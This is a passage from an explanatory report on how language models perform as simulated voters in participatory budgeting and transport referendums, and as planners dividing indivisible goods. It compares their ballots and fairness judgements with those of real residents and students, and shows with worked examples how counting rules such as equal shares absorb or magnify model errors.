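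Some of LLaMA-2's inconsistency may come from mislabeled projects. One of its sample ranked ballots lists five projects by name but gives four of them the wrong numbers. For example, it lists a free swimming area as number 2 instead of number 7. The researchers' program identified votes by project number, so if it read this ballot as written, it gave the swimming area's points to footpath gardens around train stations.

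Individual voters can also be inconsistent even when the totals are consistent. In the published samples, GPT-4's first simulated voter without a persona approved four cycling projects under open approval and divided its ten points among the same four. Its ranked ballot included none of them and instead listed, in order, car-free Sunday festivals, cooking workshops for children, speed bumps, a car-free street and the swimming area. Without a persona, "the first voter" is only a label for one random draw, and nothing links its ballots across formats. GPT-4's tau of 0.71 describes the totals of 180 such draws.

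The comparison somewhat favours the students, because they voted in six formats one after another and could remember their earlier choices, while the models' sample ballots show no sign of such memory. People's choices also change with the format in real city votes. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024), which analyses votes cast on Stanford University's participatory budgeting platform, found that residents tended to pick more expensive projects when they could approve a fixed number of projects than when their selection had to fit the budget.

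In Aarau, too, people were more consistent than the models. By Majumdar and colleagues' measure, people's choices agreed across formats 97.1 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini's 74.3 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 71.2 per cent. The small Llama 3 model scored 76.2 per cent, the highest of the language models with reported figures, because it kept choosing from the same few projects. A model that gave every resident an identical ballot would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only if the ballots also differ from one another as real residents' ballots do.

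### The order and numbering of the list

Yang and colleagues changed the list of projects in two ways, neither of which gives a voter a reason to prefer a different project. They reversed the order to test whether a project's place on the list affects its votes. They also kept the order and reversed only the numbers to test whether the labels themselves affect the vote.

Reversing the order of the projects and renumbering them both changed the results. With the order reversed, LLaMA-2's new ranking had a tau of −0.2 with its original one, so about 60 per cent of the pairs of projects swapped places. Renumbering changed its ranking less, and two of its top three projects stayed at the top. GPT-4's ranking changed less than LLaMA-2's when the order was reversed, but renumbering raised some of its lowest-ranked projects. Chance alone probably can't explain LLaMA-2's large drop, because in a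 separate test, batches of ballots from the same model at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 produced rankings that agreed with one another at a tau above 0.8.

The models did not simply pick whatever came first, since no correlation between a project's rank and its number was significant. With only 24 projects, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, and LLaMA-2's was 0.33 with the reversed order. The test could therefore have missed a moderate preference for one end of the list.

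*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models, especially smaller ones, chose heavily from the early part of lists of up to 160 options. The preference remained when the options were numbered from high to low, so position mattered more than the labels. GPT-4 in Zurich showed roughly the reverse pattern. However, the later study included factual questions and hospital records, which have correct answers, unlike a vote.

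Yang and colleagues didn't test whether order affected the students, so their study can't show whether the models were more sensitive to order than people. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied more than 29,000 local elections in California that listed candidates in random order, and found that people also give more votes to candidates at the top of the ballot. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and models directly, using a list of 48 songs in random order. Position had little effect on most of the models and a larger effect on the people, perhaps because people rarely read a long list to the end.

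Human voters are therefore also sensitive to how projects are listed, and newer models may be less so. This sensitivity matters more when one model fills in many ballots, because the same quirk can push them all in the same direction. A city could reduce this risk by giving each simulated voter a differently shuffled and numbered list. No project would then benefit systematically from its place on the list, although each ballot would still depend partly on the shuffle.

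### Reasons that sound right

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often improves performance on arithmetic and logic problems. Yang and colleagues had the simulated voters reflect on their interests before they saw the projects, so that they could not invent reasons for a choice they had already made. This tests whether the personas contained information that the models did not use when they answered without reasoning first.

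Reflection made almost no difference. GPT-4's overlap with the students' ballots stayed the same, and LLaMA-2's fell from 0.21 to 0.19, a change small enough to be chance. The collective preferences also stayed similar. A short persona doesn't contain enough information to work out a student's vote. If it doesn't mention that the student never rides a bicycle, for example, reflection won't supply that fact. Models trained to reason at length are now common, but they lack the same information. One of them, DeepSeek R1, did about as well in Aarau as the much older GPT-3.5.

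Yang and colleagues still see value in the written reasons, because they could help people understand how a simulated voter reached its decision, but the published samples suggest caution. One simulated student from the north wrote that four of its five projects were in its home district, when the list placed only two there. That mistake is easy to check, but most of the reasons, such as the remark that speed bumps can help to reduce accidents, contain no error.

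Such a reason doesn't show that the voter would make the same choice if the list changed. Suppose 40 of 180 simulated voters choose the bird houses, but 120 choose them after the researchers renumber the projects. All 120 may write that birds make a city more pleasant. An official reading the ballots from either vote would find no fault with the reasons and no mention of the numbering, yet the city might build the bird houses after one vote and not the other.

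Nearly every project on a city's list has some merit, so a fluent model can argue well for any of the 24. A good argument is therefore weak evidence of why the model chose one project over another. An official can check whether the whole procedure is stable only by rerunning the vote with changes that shouldn't affect the result and comparing the totals. People's explanations can be just as incomplete, but a resident can reconsider, complain or vote differently next time.

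### More variety at a higher temperature

The temperature test varied only the randomness of the models' responses, in steps of 0.5 from 0 to 2. At low temperatures, the simulated voters kept choosing nearly the same projects. GPT-4's ranking was closest to the students' at 1, the usual setting in ChatGPT, with a tau of 0.39. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered tau only to 0.37, but it increased the average difference between GPT-4's ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, so two ballots shared about two and a half projects out of five instead of about three and a half. LLaMA-2's ranking stayed close to random at every temperature.

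Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between diversity and accuracy. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced accuracy very little, by the equivalent of about three of the 276 pairs of projects changing order. At higher temperatures, the ballots became as varied as the students' but more random and less accurate.

The extra variety doesn't represent particular people, because these 180 GPT-4 voters had no personas and all had the same description. That might not matter to a city that needed only the totals, but someone whose missing ballot was filled in by the model would get a random draw from the ballots GPT-4 produces for students in general.

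Simulated answers can also vary too much. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared how models and people chose between designs in 78 tasks. It measured the spread of choices with entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone chose the same design and 1 means an even split. Entropy averaged 0.93 for the simulated answers and 0.86 for the real ones, so people had clearer favourites than the simulated answers showed. Less often, the models all chose one design while people were evenly divided. The right temperature for one ballot may therefore be wrong for the next, and a city can't tune it without real votes to compare with.

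### One model or another

The two models in the Zurich simulation had different favourites, so whoever picks the model also influences the result. This problem remains with newer models. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) simulated a referendum on transport policies, with ranked ballots from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In two versions of the referendum, GPT-4o's ballots made policy 10 the winner. Claude's ballots produced two winners each time, policies 10 and 1 in one version and policies 1 and 4 in the other. Claude's votes were also more dispersed, with about 50 per cent more entropy overall.

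Another approach has one model choose the projects for everyone, without simulating voters. Damle and Faltings (2025) tested this in *LLMs for Resource Allocation* with two versions of Llama 3.1 and with Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They used 24 small participatory budgets, each with 10 or 20 projects and about 75 voters recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for short tasks. In some runs the model was given the votes, while in others it had to infer what the voters wanted from only the projects, the budget, and the voters' age, sex and education.

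The models performed competitively with this limited information, and sometimes chose a better set of projects than when they had the actual votes. Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that models can infer a community's preferences. But the votes are strictly better information about what these voters want than their age and education are. A model that does worse with the votes is probably adding up a large table of numbers incorrectly, which an ordinary program does perfectly. A model can also do well by using general knowledge of what is popular, as the models in the Brazilian experiment may have done.

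## How counting rules absorb or magnify a model's errors

Whether a wrong ballot changes which projects win depends on the counting rule as well as the model.

### The greedy count and equal shares

The greedy count funds projects in order of their votes, while the method of equal shares starts from the voters' money. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, an online guide, describes the version for approval ballots, which works as follows:

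1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Rule out every project whose supporters can't cover its cost with the money they have left.
3. Fund the remaining project with the highest effective vote count, and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no project is affordable.

The effective vote count is the number of supporters, adjusted for how much each can pay. A supporter who has spent everything counts as zero votes, and one who can pay only half as much as the others counts as half a vote, so people who have paid for one winner have less influence over the next.

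Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100, so each has 10. Six want A and B, which cost 50 each, and four want C, which costs 40. The greedy count funds A and B, which have six votes each. Under equal shares, the six have 60 between them, so they pay for A (if ties go in alphabetical order) but can't afford B with the remaining 10. The other four have exactly 40 and pay for C.

If one of C's supporters abstains, the rule divides the budget among nine people. C's three remaining supporters have 33.33 between them, which isn't enough. An AI representative that correctly votes for C on the absent person's behalf restores the original result. One that wrongly votes for A and B leaves C's supporters with only 30.

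| Ballots counted | Greedy count | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| All ten voters | A and B | A and C |
| One supporter of C missing | A and B | A |
| Correct AI ballot added | A and B | A and C |
| Wrong AI ballot added | A and B | A |

The greedy result never changes, but only because C's four supporters had no effect on it. A single ballot can change the equal shares result because the rule gives the minority a claim on the budget that depends on its size. The opposite happens if a model mistakes one of the six for a supporter of C. Every project then has five votes, so the greedy result depends on how the city breaks ties, while equal shares still funds A and C.

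Under the greedy count, then, an error matters if it changes the order of projects near the point where the money runs out. Under equal shares, it matters if it moves a project's supporters across the line between being able and unable to pay. A project that costs c out of a budget b is affordable to its s supporters among n voters if

s / n ≥ c / b

provided that they haven't spent their money on something else. *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) uses the same inequality in a standard of fair representation. If a group that large agrees on a set of projects, at least one member must approve as many of the funded projects as the set contains.

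In Aarau, 50,000 francs divided among 1,703 voters is about 29 francs each. The public herb garden, at 800 francs, needed roughly 28 supporters with money to spare, while a proposal for climate days, at 24,000 francs, needed about 818. A model could misread hundreds of ballots without sinking the herb garden, as long as those 28 remained. (Aarau's voters gave points rather than approvals, so the figures are approximate.)

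The plain rule can also leave money unspent, as it does with half the budget when C fails. Cities therefore usually run it with a notional budget larger than the real one. *Method of Equal Shares* (2023), an online calculator, has a setting that raises every voter's share one unit at a time and then spends any remainder by the greedy count. In the example, larger shares let C win after the abstention, because its three supporters can afford it once each has 13.33, while B's six supporters would need 16.67 each. After the wrong AI ballot, C still becomes affordable first, at 13.33 against 14.29 for B. After a second wrong ballot, B becomes affordable first, because its eight supporters would need only 12.50 each and C's remaining two would need 20. If the city spent the remainder by the greedy count without first raising the shares, B would replace C after a single abstention.

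### The 363 elections

Majumdar and colleagues tested the two rules with real ballots in the study that includes the Aarau vote. The version published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026 reports more than 50,000 voting personas in 363 elections. An earlier preprint covered 81 elections, and by April 2025 they had covered 306.

Each of these elections is one combination of voters, model, ballot format, persona contents and counting rule. All 363 draw on five groups of people: respondents to American election surveys in 2012, 2016 and 2020 (21 elections), residents of Aarau who chose among five hypothetical projects in a survey (207), and voters in the real Aarau budget (135). Reusing the same groups shows how much the results depend on the model or the rule, but the 363 elections are not independent tests. Most of the personas represent American voters choosing between two candidates. The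 real budget vote accounts for 3,030 personas, because six models each represented 505 people.

The six models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3. The researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2025, and used only GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 for the American elections. The models matched individual ballots well in those elections, much less well in the five-project survey, and worst in the real budget vote. The winning projects matched significantly better than the ballots did, especially under equal shares and Phragmén's method, another proportional rule.

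The winners under equal shares were also 12.2 per cent more consistent across ballot formats than those under the greedy count, and more than 80 per cent of them stayed the same between points and approvals. In the survey, people filled in all three formats themselves, but for the real vote the researchers derived people's approval and single-choice ballots from the points they had given. This is largely why the human ballots from that vote agree across formats.

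Equal shares is also stable when no AI is involved. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) recounted real elections in which voters had given points to projects, treating every project a voter gave any points as approved. The projects funded under equal shares changed much less than those funded by the greedy count. In the experiment that showed how sensitive the greedy count is to turnout, Fairstein and colleagues found that equal shares gave stable results even when most people didn't vote, and that the ballot format made little difference.

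Part of this stability arises because equal shares tends to pick more winners, and longer lists of winners overlap more by chance. In Aarau, it funded 17 projects, ten more than the greedy count would have, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024). It can fund more projects by passing over an expensive, popular one in favour of several cheap ones. Two random selections of 17 projects from 33 share about half their projects, while two random selections of seven share about a fifth. When Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners, equal shares was still more robust, but by much less.

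### Ballots for the people who stay away

The test of AI ballots for likely abstainers, described earlier, used 252 Aarau voters, of whom 115 had weak digital skills, 126 had low engagement and 106 had low trust. The researchers removed one group at a time, replaced some or all of its ballots with a model's, and measured success as

recovery = (C_AI − C_absent) / (1 − C_absent)

where C_absent is how well the winners without the group match the full-turnout winners, and C_AI is the same match after the model's ballots have gone in. If the absences lower the match to 80 per cent and the model raises it to 90, recovery is 50 per cent. It is negative if the model makes the result worse.

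When GPT-3.5 represented up to three quarters of the low-engagement group, recovery under equal shares was up to 50 per cent higher than when it represented random voters. It was up to 40 per cent higher for people with weak digital skills and up to 25 per cent higher for people with low trust. Across all three groups, the two proportional rules recovered on average 7.5 per cent more than the greedy count, or 6.7 per cent more when the rules chose equal numbers of winners. GPT-4o mini performed about as well as GPT-3.5, and both did better than GPT-3 and Llama 3.

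The researchers attribute the difference between the groups and the random voters to whose preferences go missing. When people drop out at random, those who remain still want roughly the same things on average, so the result mostly becomes noisier. When people with low trust drop out, the projects they favour lose support together, and AI ballots cast on their behalf can bring those projects back. For voters with an active profile and none of the three traits, AI ballots worked no better than for random voters.

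The study's supplement also counts the projects that the model's ballots corrected:

| Group replaced | Equal shares: winners restored | Equal shares: wrong winners removed | Greedy: winners restored | Greedy: wrong winners removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak digital skills | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Low engagement | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low trust | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The two rules have the same total for every group. Equal shares more often restored a project that had lost its place because of the absences, which matters to the people who wanted it, but the model didn't correct more projects under equal shares. Representing random voters already corrected between 1.3 and 2.5 projects on average, so the large percentages reflect a difference of less than one project.

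Recovery also varied by neighbourhood. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, the researchers removed the likely abstainers of one district at a time and compared the recovery with that for an equal number of random voters. Recovery was lower for the likely abstainers in two of 17 districts under equal shares and in seven under the greedy count. The difference ranged from 22.2 in Zelgli under equal shares to −17.2 in another district under the greedy count.

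The model's individual ballots match poorly, so it may be restoring winners from general information about what residents like. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it changes which voters the model represents but still uses the model's ballots. Adding ballots generated without personas, as in Zurich, would show how much the personas contributed.

In the five-project survey, leaving out the likely abstainers did not change the winners under equal shares, so the AI ballots had nothing to correct and the stability came entirely from the rule. Leaving them out did change the result under the greedy rule, and the AI ballots helped to restore it.

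Real abstainers may be harder to represent, since even the "low engagement" group had voted and answered two surveys. About 78 per cent of the participants in the Aarau data leaned left, and two thirds were in the two highest education levels. In the Brazilian experiment, models best predicted the choices of these kinds of people.

### When errors cancel

The ten-voter example is too small for errors to cancel, but they can in a larger version. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters want A and B, the other 400 want C, and the costs are the same fractions of the budget as in the ten-voter example. Under the plain version of equal shares, C needs 400 supporters.

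Suppose a model fills in every ballot and mistakes one person in ten for a member of the other group, independently of the rest. C loses about 40 real supporters and gains about 60 false ones, which gives it 420. That total has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so C wins about 98 times in 100, despite about 100 wrong ballots. Now suppose the model overlooks one in ten of C's supporters and makes no other mistakes. Only 40 ballots are wrong, but the count gives C only 360 supporters, and it loses. Topping up the voters' shares would protect C until the model had overlooked about 115 of its 400 supporters.

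Errors can also be linked without having a known direction. If each of N ballots is wrong with probability p, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the share of wrong ballots is

p(1 − p) · [1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ρ]

With p at 10 per cent, 1,000 voters and no correlation, the standard deviation is slightly under one percentage point. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 9.5 points. Adding voters shrinks the first term in the bracket but not the second, so a larger electorate does little to reduce the effect of shared errors. Such errors are likely when one model fills in every ballot from the same kind of prompt. Renumbering the project list in Zurich, for example, affected all the simulated voters.

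The American elections show how far shared errors can move a total. The table gives the winner's lead over the runner-up, in percentage points, among survey respondents and among their AI representatives.

| Year | Respondents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| 2016 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| 2020 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

The models got the winner right in each election. But GPT-4o mini understated the lead in 2020 by 10.7 points, and an error of that size and direction would have reversed the result in 2016. Both models overstated the lead in 2012 and 2016 and understated it in 2020, so averaging them would not have cancelled the error, and nothing else in a simple majority count would have corrected it.

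Models make some of the same errors for people with similar views. Majumdar and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how well a model's ballot would match a voter's, and examined which of the voter's traits mattered. In Aarau, the match was better for voters who supported families, public space or the environment, and worse for those who supported elderly people. In the American elections, it was better for voters on the left and worse for white voters. The researchers interpret some of these traits as signs of human biases, and link support for public space, for example, to a preference for quick rewards. This is a strong claim, since people may support public space simply because they value it.

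The traits matter for the count because people who share them tend to want the same projects. If a model keeps misreading residents who care about elderly people, projects for older residents all lose votes. Under equal shares, they also lose those supporters' money. Cheap projects may survive, but an expensive one that depends on that group probably won't. The claim that proportional rules resist a model's errors therefore holds best for cheap projects and for errors scattered across the electorate.

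*Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) proposes measuring how close a result is to changing by flipping approvals at random and finding the lowest level of noise at which the winners change at least half the time. A city could calculate this for its own ballots before adding any from a model. But random flips imitate scattered errors, and a result that withstands them may still change if a model makes errors in the same direction across one group's ballots. The city could test for that by altering the group's ballots in one direction, or by filling them in again with a different model.

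### Referendums on public transport

In the simulated transport referendums mentioned earlier, the winner in Chicago changed with the model but not with the ballot format. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* gave one AI representative to each of Chicago's 77 community areas and Houston's 88 neighbourhoods. The representatives voted on 27 combinations of bus fare, sales tax and driver charges, with three levels of each. Each representative was told to consider residents' income and how easily they could get around, then vote for what best served its area.

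For Chicago, the researchers used GPT-4o to compare three kinds of ballot. The AI representatives ranked five policies, approved exactly five, or approved as many as they liked. Instant runoff decided the ranked vote, and the policy with the most approvals won the other two. The same policy won every time. It combined a 1 per cent sales tax, a 75-cent fare and a 50-cent charge per car trip. The researchers take this as evidence that the outcome doesn't depend much on the voting method.

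Agreement among the AI representatives could explain it just as well. Nearly all of GPT-4o's first choices had the same tax rate, and the voting rule makes little difference when voters want the same thing. The researchers also ran the referendum with a generic average resident of Chicago. The winners were the same, in the same proportion of rounds, as when the 77 AI representatives had data on their own areas, though the local data spread the votes over more policies. If GPT-4o was wrong about what Chicagoans want, it was wrong in much the same way in all 77 areas, and none of the three ballot formats could have corrected that.

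No human votes were available to check GPT-4o's result against. The benchmark was a mathematical model of travel in each city, used to calculate which policy had the highest total benefit to travellers and which was best for the worst-off traveller. In Chicago, GPT-4o's winner differed from the policy with the highest total benefit only in having a sales tax of 1 per cent instead of 1.5. In Houston, the same policy was best on both measures, and GPT-4o's winner differed from it only in having a sales tax of 0.5 per cent instead of 1.5.

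The paper describes the votes as broadly in line with the benchmark and leaves any comparison with residents' actual preferences to future work. But it starts from the premise that residents often reject what such travel models recommend. The AI representatives also received the travel model's estimates of journey times and costs before voting, so some agreement with it was to be expected.

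## Dividing goods among others

A counting rule such as equal shares has a built-in idea of fairness. A language model asked only to divide scarce goods fairly has to supply its own. Researchers have tested this by making the model a planner who receives nothing. It sees how much each person values each item and decides who gets what, as an executor might when a family can't agree about an inheritance.

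### Five criteria and one small problem

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) uses a small example to distinguish the main fairness criteria. Two people, say Nora and Paul, must share three goods: a desk, a lamp and a rug. Each number is the value of one good to one person.

| | Desk | Lamp | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Paul | 35 | 40 | 25 |

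A person's payoff is the sum of their values for the goods they receive. The planner can't split a good but may throw it away. Each of the three goods can therefore go to either person or be thrown away, which makes 3³ = 27 possible divisions. Four of the criteria each lead to a different division.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Nora gets | Paul gets | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equitability | The smallest gap between payoffs | Rug | Desk | 35 and 35 |
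| Envy-freeness | Nobody values another's bundle above their own | Desk | Lamp | 45 and 40 |
| Rawlsian maximin | The highest payoff for the worst-off person | Desk | Lamp and rug | 45 and 65 |
| Total welfare | The highest sum of payoffs | Desk and rug | Lamp | 80 and 40 |

If uᵢ is person i's payoff, equitability minimises

maxᵢ uᵢ − minᵢ uᵢ

The maximin rule, which takes its name from John Rawls, maximises minᵢ uᵢ, and total welfare maximises Σᵢ uᵢ. Envy-freeness requires that

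vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people i and j

where Aᵢ is the bundle that person i receives and vᵢ is what a bundle is worth to i. It compares bundles only by one person's own values, so a planner can check it without assuming that Nora's 35 and Paul's 35 are the same amount of satisfaction. Equitability needs that assumption.

The equal division isn't envy-free, because Nora has the rug and would rather have Paul's desk. It also wastes the lamp, because giving it to either of them would make their totals unequal. The envy-free division wastes the rug. Giving Nora the rug and Paul the lamp is also envy-free, but wastes the desk. No envy-free division uses all three goods. Each person's values add up to 100, so both would need a bundle worth at least 50 to them, and none of the eight ways to hand out all three goods gives them both that much.

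The fifth criterion is Pareto optimality, which a division meets if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Five of the 27 divisions meet it, including the one that gives Nora everything, so it is a test for waste and has little to do with fairness. The equal division fails badly, because both people would be better off under the maximin division.

### What students in Bonn thought was fair

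The human answers come from Herreiner and Puppe's *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (2007). In 2001 they gave a questionnaire with ten such problems to 267 students at the University of Bonn, 216 in economics and 51 in law. The goods were labeled with letters, and each recipient's values for them added up to 100. In eight of the problems the student acted as an outside arbiter, and in the other two as one of the recipients. Herreiner and Puppe asked the students for the fairest division and told them that there were no correct answers.

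In the first problem, two people share two goods of roughly equal worth and a third worth only 5 to either of them. Most students preferred wasting the third good to widening the gap between the two people. Seventy per cent threw it away, which left payoffs of 49 and 48, and another 23 per cent gave it to the person with less, which made the payoffs 49 and 53.

Many students accepted some inequality when it gave everyone more. In the fifth problem, one division gives three people 45 each, and another gives them 52, 48 and 51. Half the students chose the second and only 9 per cent chose the first. The students were more evenly split on the sixth problem.

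| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Second person | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Third person | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

| Payoffs | Criteria met | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | Equitability | 32.6% |
| 48, 60, 52 | Envy-freeness, maximin, Pareto optimality | 28.1% |
| 48, 40, 52 | Envy-freeness | 18.4% |
| 48, 20, 97 | Total welfare, Pareto optimality | 7.9% |

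Students who preferred the most popular answer accepted less for all three people than the second most popular answer gives, in order to avoid a gap of 12 points between them. Herreiner and Puppe, in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, found something similar when people bargained over goods. How well off people were relative to one another mattered more than whether anyone wanted someone else's bundle.

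The benchmark depends somewhat on who answered the questionnaire. Among students who gave one of the top three answers to the sixth problem, half of the law students chose 48, 60 and 52, compared with 32 per cent of the economics students. A survey with more law students would have shown less support for strict equality. Whether students had been taught theories of fairness made hardly any difference.

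### The same problems put to four models

Hosseini and Khanna gave the ten problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Each model answered each problem 100 times at a temperature of 1. Each prompt contained only one problem, whereas the students had seen all ten together. The model could first answer in any form, and a second prompt asked it to restate the division in a fixed format.

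In the sixth problem, GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 answers, and the other three models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often gave the division with payoffs of 48, 60 and 52 (43 and 57 per cent of their answers, respectively). Gemini most often gave 48, 40 and 52 (29 per cent). These answers were also common among the students. Llama chose 48, 20 and 97 in 69 per cent of its answers, a division that few students considered fair.

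In predicting an individual student's choice, a model that always answered 48, 60 and 52 would do only slightly worse than one that always chose equality, agreeing with 28 per cent of the students rather than 33 per cent. As a description of the group, though, the answers leave out the most common opinion.

The table below shows the percentage of answers that met each criterion across all ten problems. One answer can meet several criteria, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

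| Criterion | Students | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equitability | 30.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Envy-freeness | 43.8 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 25.8 | 38.6 |
| Maximin | 34.4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| Total welfare | 12.4 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 36.2 | 16.8 |
| Pareto optimality | 45.8 | 68.7 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 39.7 |

Comparing one row with another can mislead, because some criteria are much easier to meet by chance. In the fifth problem, for example, 28 divisions are envy-free and only one is perfectly equal. Within the equitability row, students and models were equally likely to meet the criterion by chance, but the students met it more than three times as often as any model.

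Like the students, the models threw away the good of small value in the first problem and in a similar one with three people.

Three of the problems include some money, which the planner can split in any way. The seventh problem has three goods and 5 units of money. The obvious way of giving one good to each person leaves payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, and giving all the money to the second person makes all three payoffs equal. This division was chosen by 55.1 per cent of the students, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's.

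The same 5 units could have gone to the third person instead, who values the first person's good at 50 and therefore envies them. Only 12.7 per cent of the students used the money that way, so when they had to choose between removing a gap and removing envy, most removed the gap. The models rarely did either. In further problems that Hosseini and Khanna wrote themselves, GPT-4o used money to equalise payoffs much more often than the other three models. Where everyone valued the goods identically, those three split the money equally, even though the goods had left people with unequal payoffs.

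### Choosing from a menu

In the tests so far, the models had to work out a division themselves. Hosseini and Khanna then gave them four or five finished divisions for each of five problems and asked which was fairest. For four of the problems, the options were the students' most frequent answers. The fifth problem was Nora and Paul's.

GPT-4o now chose the equal division in more than 60 per cent of its answers to every problem, and Claude chose it in more than 70 per cent of its answers to every problem except the one with money. In the sixth problem, the two models had proposed an equal division once in 200 combined answers, but both now selected it more than 80 per cent of the time. Gemini selected equal divisions in less than 2 per cent of its answers and Llama in less than 1 per cent. In every problem, Gemini most often chose the division with the highest total welfare.

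A second menu for two of the problems contained only unequal divisions. In the second problem, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72 points. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap in 89 per cent of its answers and Claude in 73 per cent. Gemini chose the largest in 93 per cent and Llama in 73 per cent.

Gemini seems to have chosen by total welfare and, when totals tied, to have leaned towards equality. Its choices can look indifferent to inequality, but the division with the 72-point gap also has by far the highest total payoff, at 157 against 120 for the next best. In the version with money, three of the five options tie for the highest total. All 100 of Gemini's answers were among those three, and its most frequent choice was the one with the smallest gap of the three.

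Hosseini and Khanna conclude that GPT-4o is closer to human values when it selects an allocation from a menu than when it generates one. The fifth and sixth problems don't support this. In the sixth, a model that picks equality more than 80 per cent of the time is further from the students' 33 per cent than one that almost never does. In the fifth, GPT-4o and Claude mostly selected 45 for each person from a menu that also offered 52, 48 and 51. Half of the students had preferred that unequal allocation, which gives everyone more than 45 but leaves a gap of 4 points.

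The comparison also mixes two tasks, finding a division and choosing one from a list. The students were given only the first, which the models also started with. Some students who gave another answer may have missed the equal division and might have chosen it from a list.

### Different values or a failed search

One possible explanation for the reversal is that the models' first answers reveal what they treat as fair, which would mean that they give efficiency more weight than people do. Another is that GPT-4o and Claude would have proposed equal divisions if they had been able to find them. In *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, a summary of his research, Khanna (2026) describes a "value–action gap" and suggests that the models have difficulty computing equality.

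The procedures in the models' written explanations support the second reading. Hosseini and Khanna describe them as greedy, meaning that the model hands out goods one at a time to people who value them highly and doesn't revise earlier choices. In the sixth problem, giving each good to whoever values it most produces payoffs of 48, 20 and 97. Giving each person their favourite good produces payoffs of 48, 40 and 52, with one good left over. If that good then goes to the second person, who values it most, the payoffs become 48, 60 and 52. These simple steps produce three of the four common answers.

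No such procedure produces the fourth division, the equal one. In it, the first and third people get their second-favourite goods and the second person gets two lesser ones, so nobody gets their favourite. With four goods and three people there are 4⁴ = 256 possible divisions, and a planner has to search them for one that gives all three people the same total. The students also often explained their answers with a simple procedure, usually giving each person their favourite good. A third of them nevertheless found the equal division, perhaps because they had pencils, time and an instruction to study the tables carefully.

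Hosseini and Khanna tested the models more directly by telling them what to look for. With perfect equality as its explicit objective, GPT-4o succeeded in 16 per cent of its answers to Nora and Paul's problem, 13 per cent for the second problem, 3 per cent for the fifth and 37 per cent for the seventh. Claude's rates were 12, 6, 0 and 2 per cent. A persona that "cares" about equality gave similar results. When the objective was total welfare, Claude succeeded between 85 and 100 per cent of the time. If a model is told to find an equal division among 27 possibilities and misses it, a preference for something else can't be the only reason.

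The models also made plain mistakes in their explanations, such as saying that the smaller of two values was larger or applying the wrong definition of a criterion. In the seventh problem, the equal division wastes neither goods nor money, so a dislike of waste can't explain why the models rarely proposed it.

Adding a worked example to the prompt, which listed the fair and efficient divisions of another problem, helped in some cases. GPT-4o's share of equal divisions rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the seventh problem, and in the second problem GPT-4o reached 28 per cent and Claude 44 per cent. In the sixth problem, GPT-4o's share rose from 1 to 3 per cent and Claude's stayed at 0. In the second and seventh problems, but not the sixth, the equal division is also the maximin division, which gives the worst-off person as much as possible. The example may therefore have led the models to help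 the worst-off person more than to equalise payoffs.

The first reading fits Gemini and Llama better, because they passed over equality even when it was one of the options. All four models also maximised total welfare more often when the prompt left out the word "fair" and asked for the "most desirable" division, or just for a division. This may reflect a preference for efficiency, or it may only reflect ease, since total welfare is the one criterion that a planner can satisfy by looking at each good separately.

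Much of the evidence is hard to reconcile with the assumption, common to both readings, that a model has a settled view. Shuffling the order of the goods or the people changed the most frequent answer of every model except GPT-4o in some versions of the second and sixth problems. Asking for the fixed format without a free answer first changed the most frequent answer in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o, five for Llama, six for Gemini and seven for Claude. With that format, Gemini gave the same division in 99 of 100 answers to the fifth problem, but in only 7 after the goods were shuffled.

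The planner's own position also affected some models' answers. The ninth problem is nearly the same as the sixth, but the planner is now the second person. The students' answers didn't change significantly. Claude's most frequent division gave the second person 60 when Claude was an outsider and 40 when Claude was that person. GPT-4o's went from 60 to 20. This may not be generosity, because some models favoured themselves in other roles.

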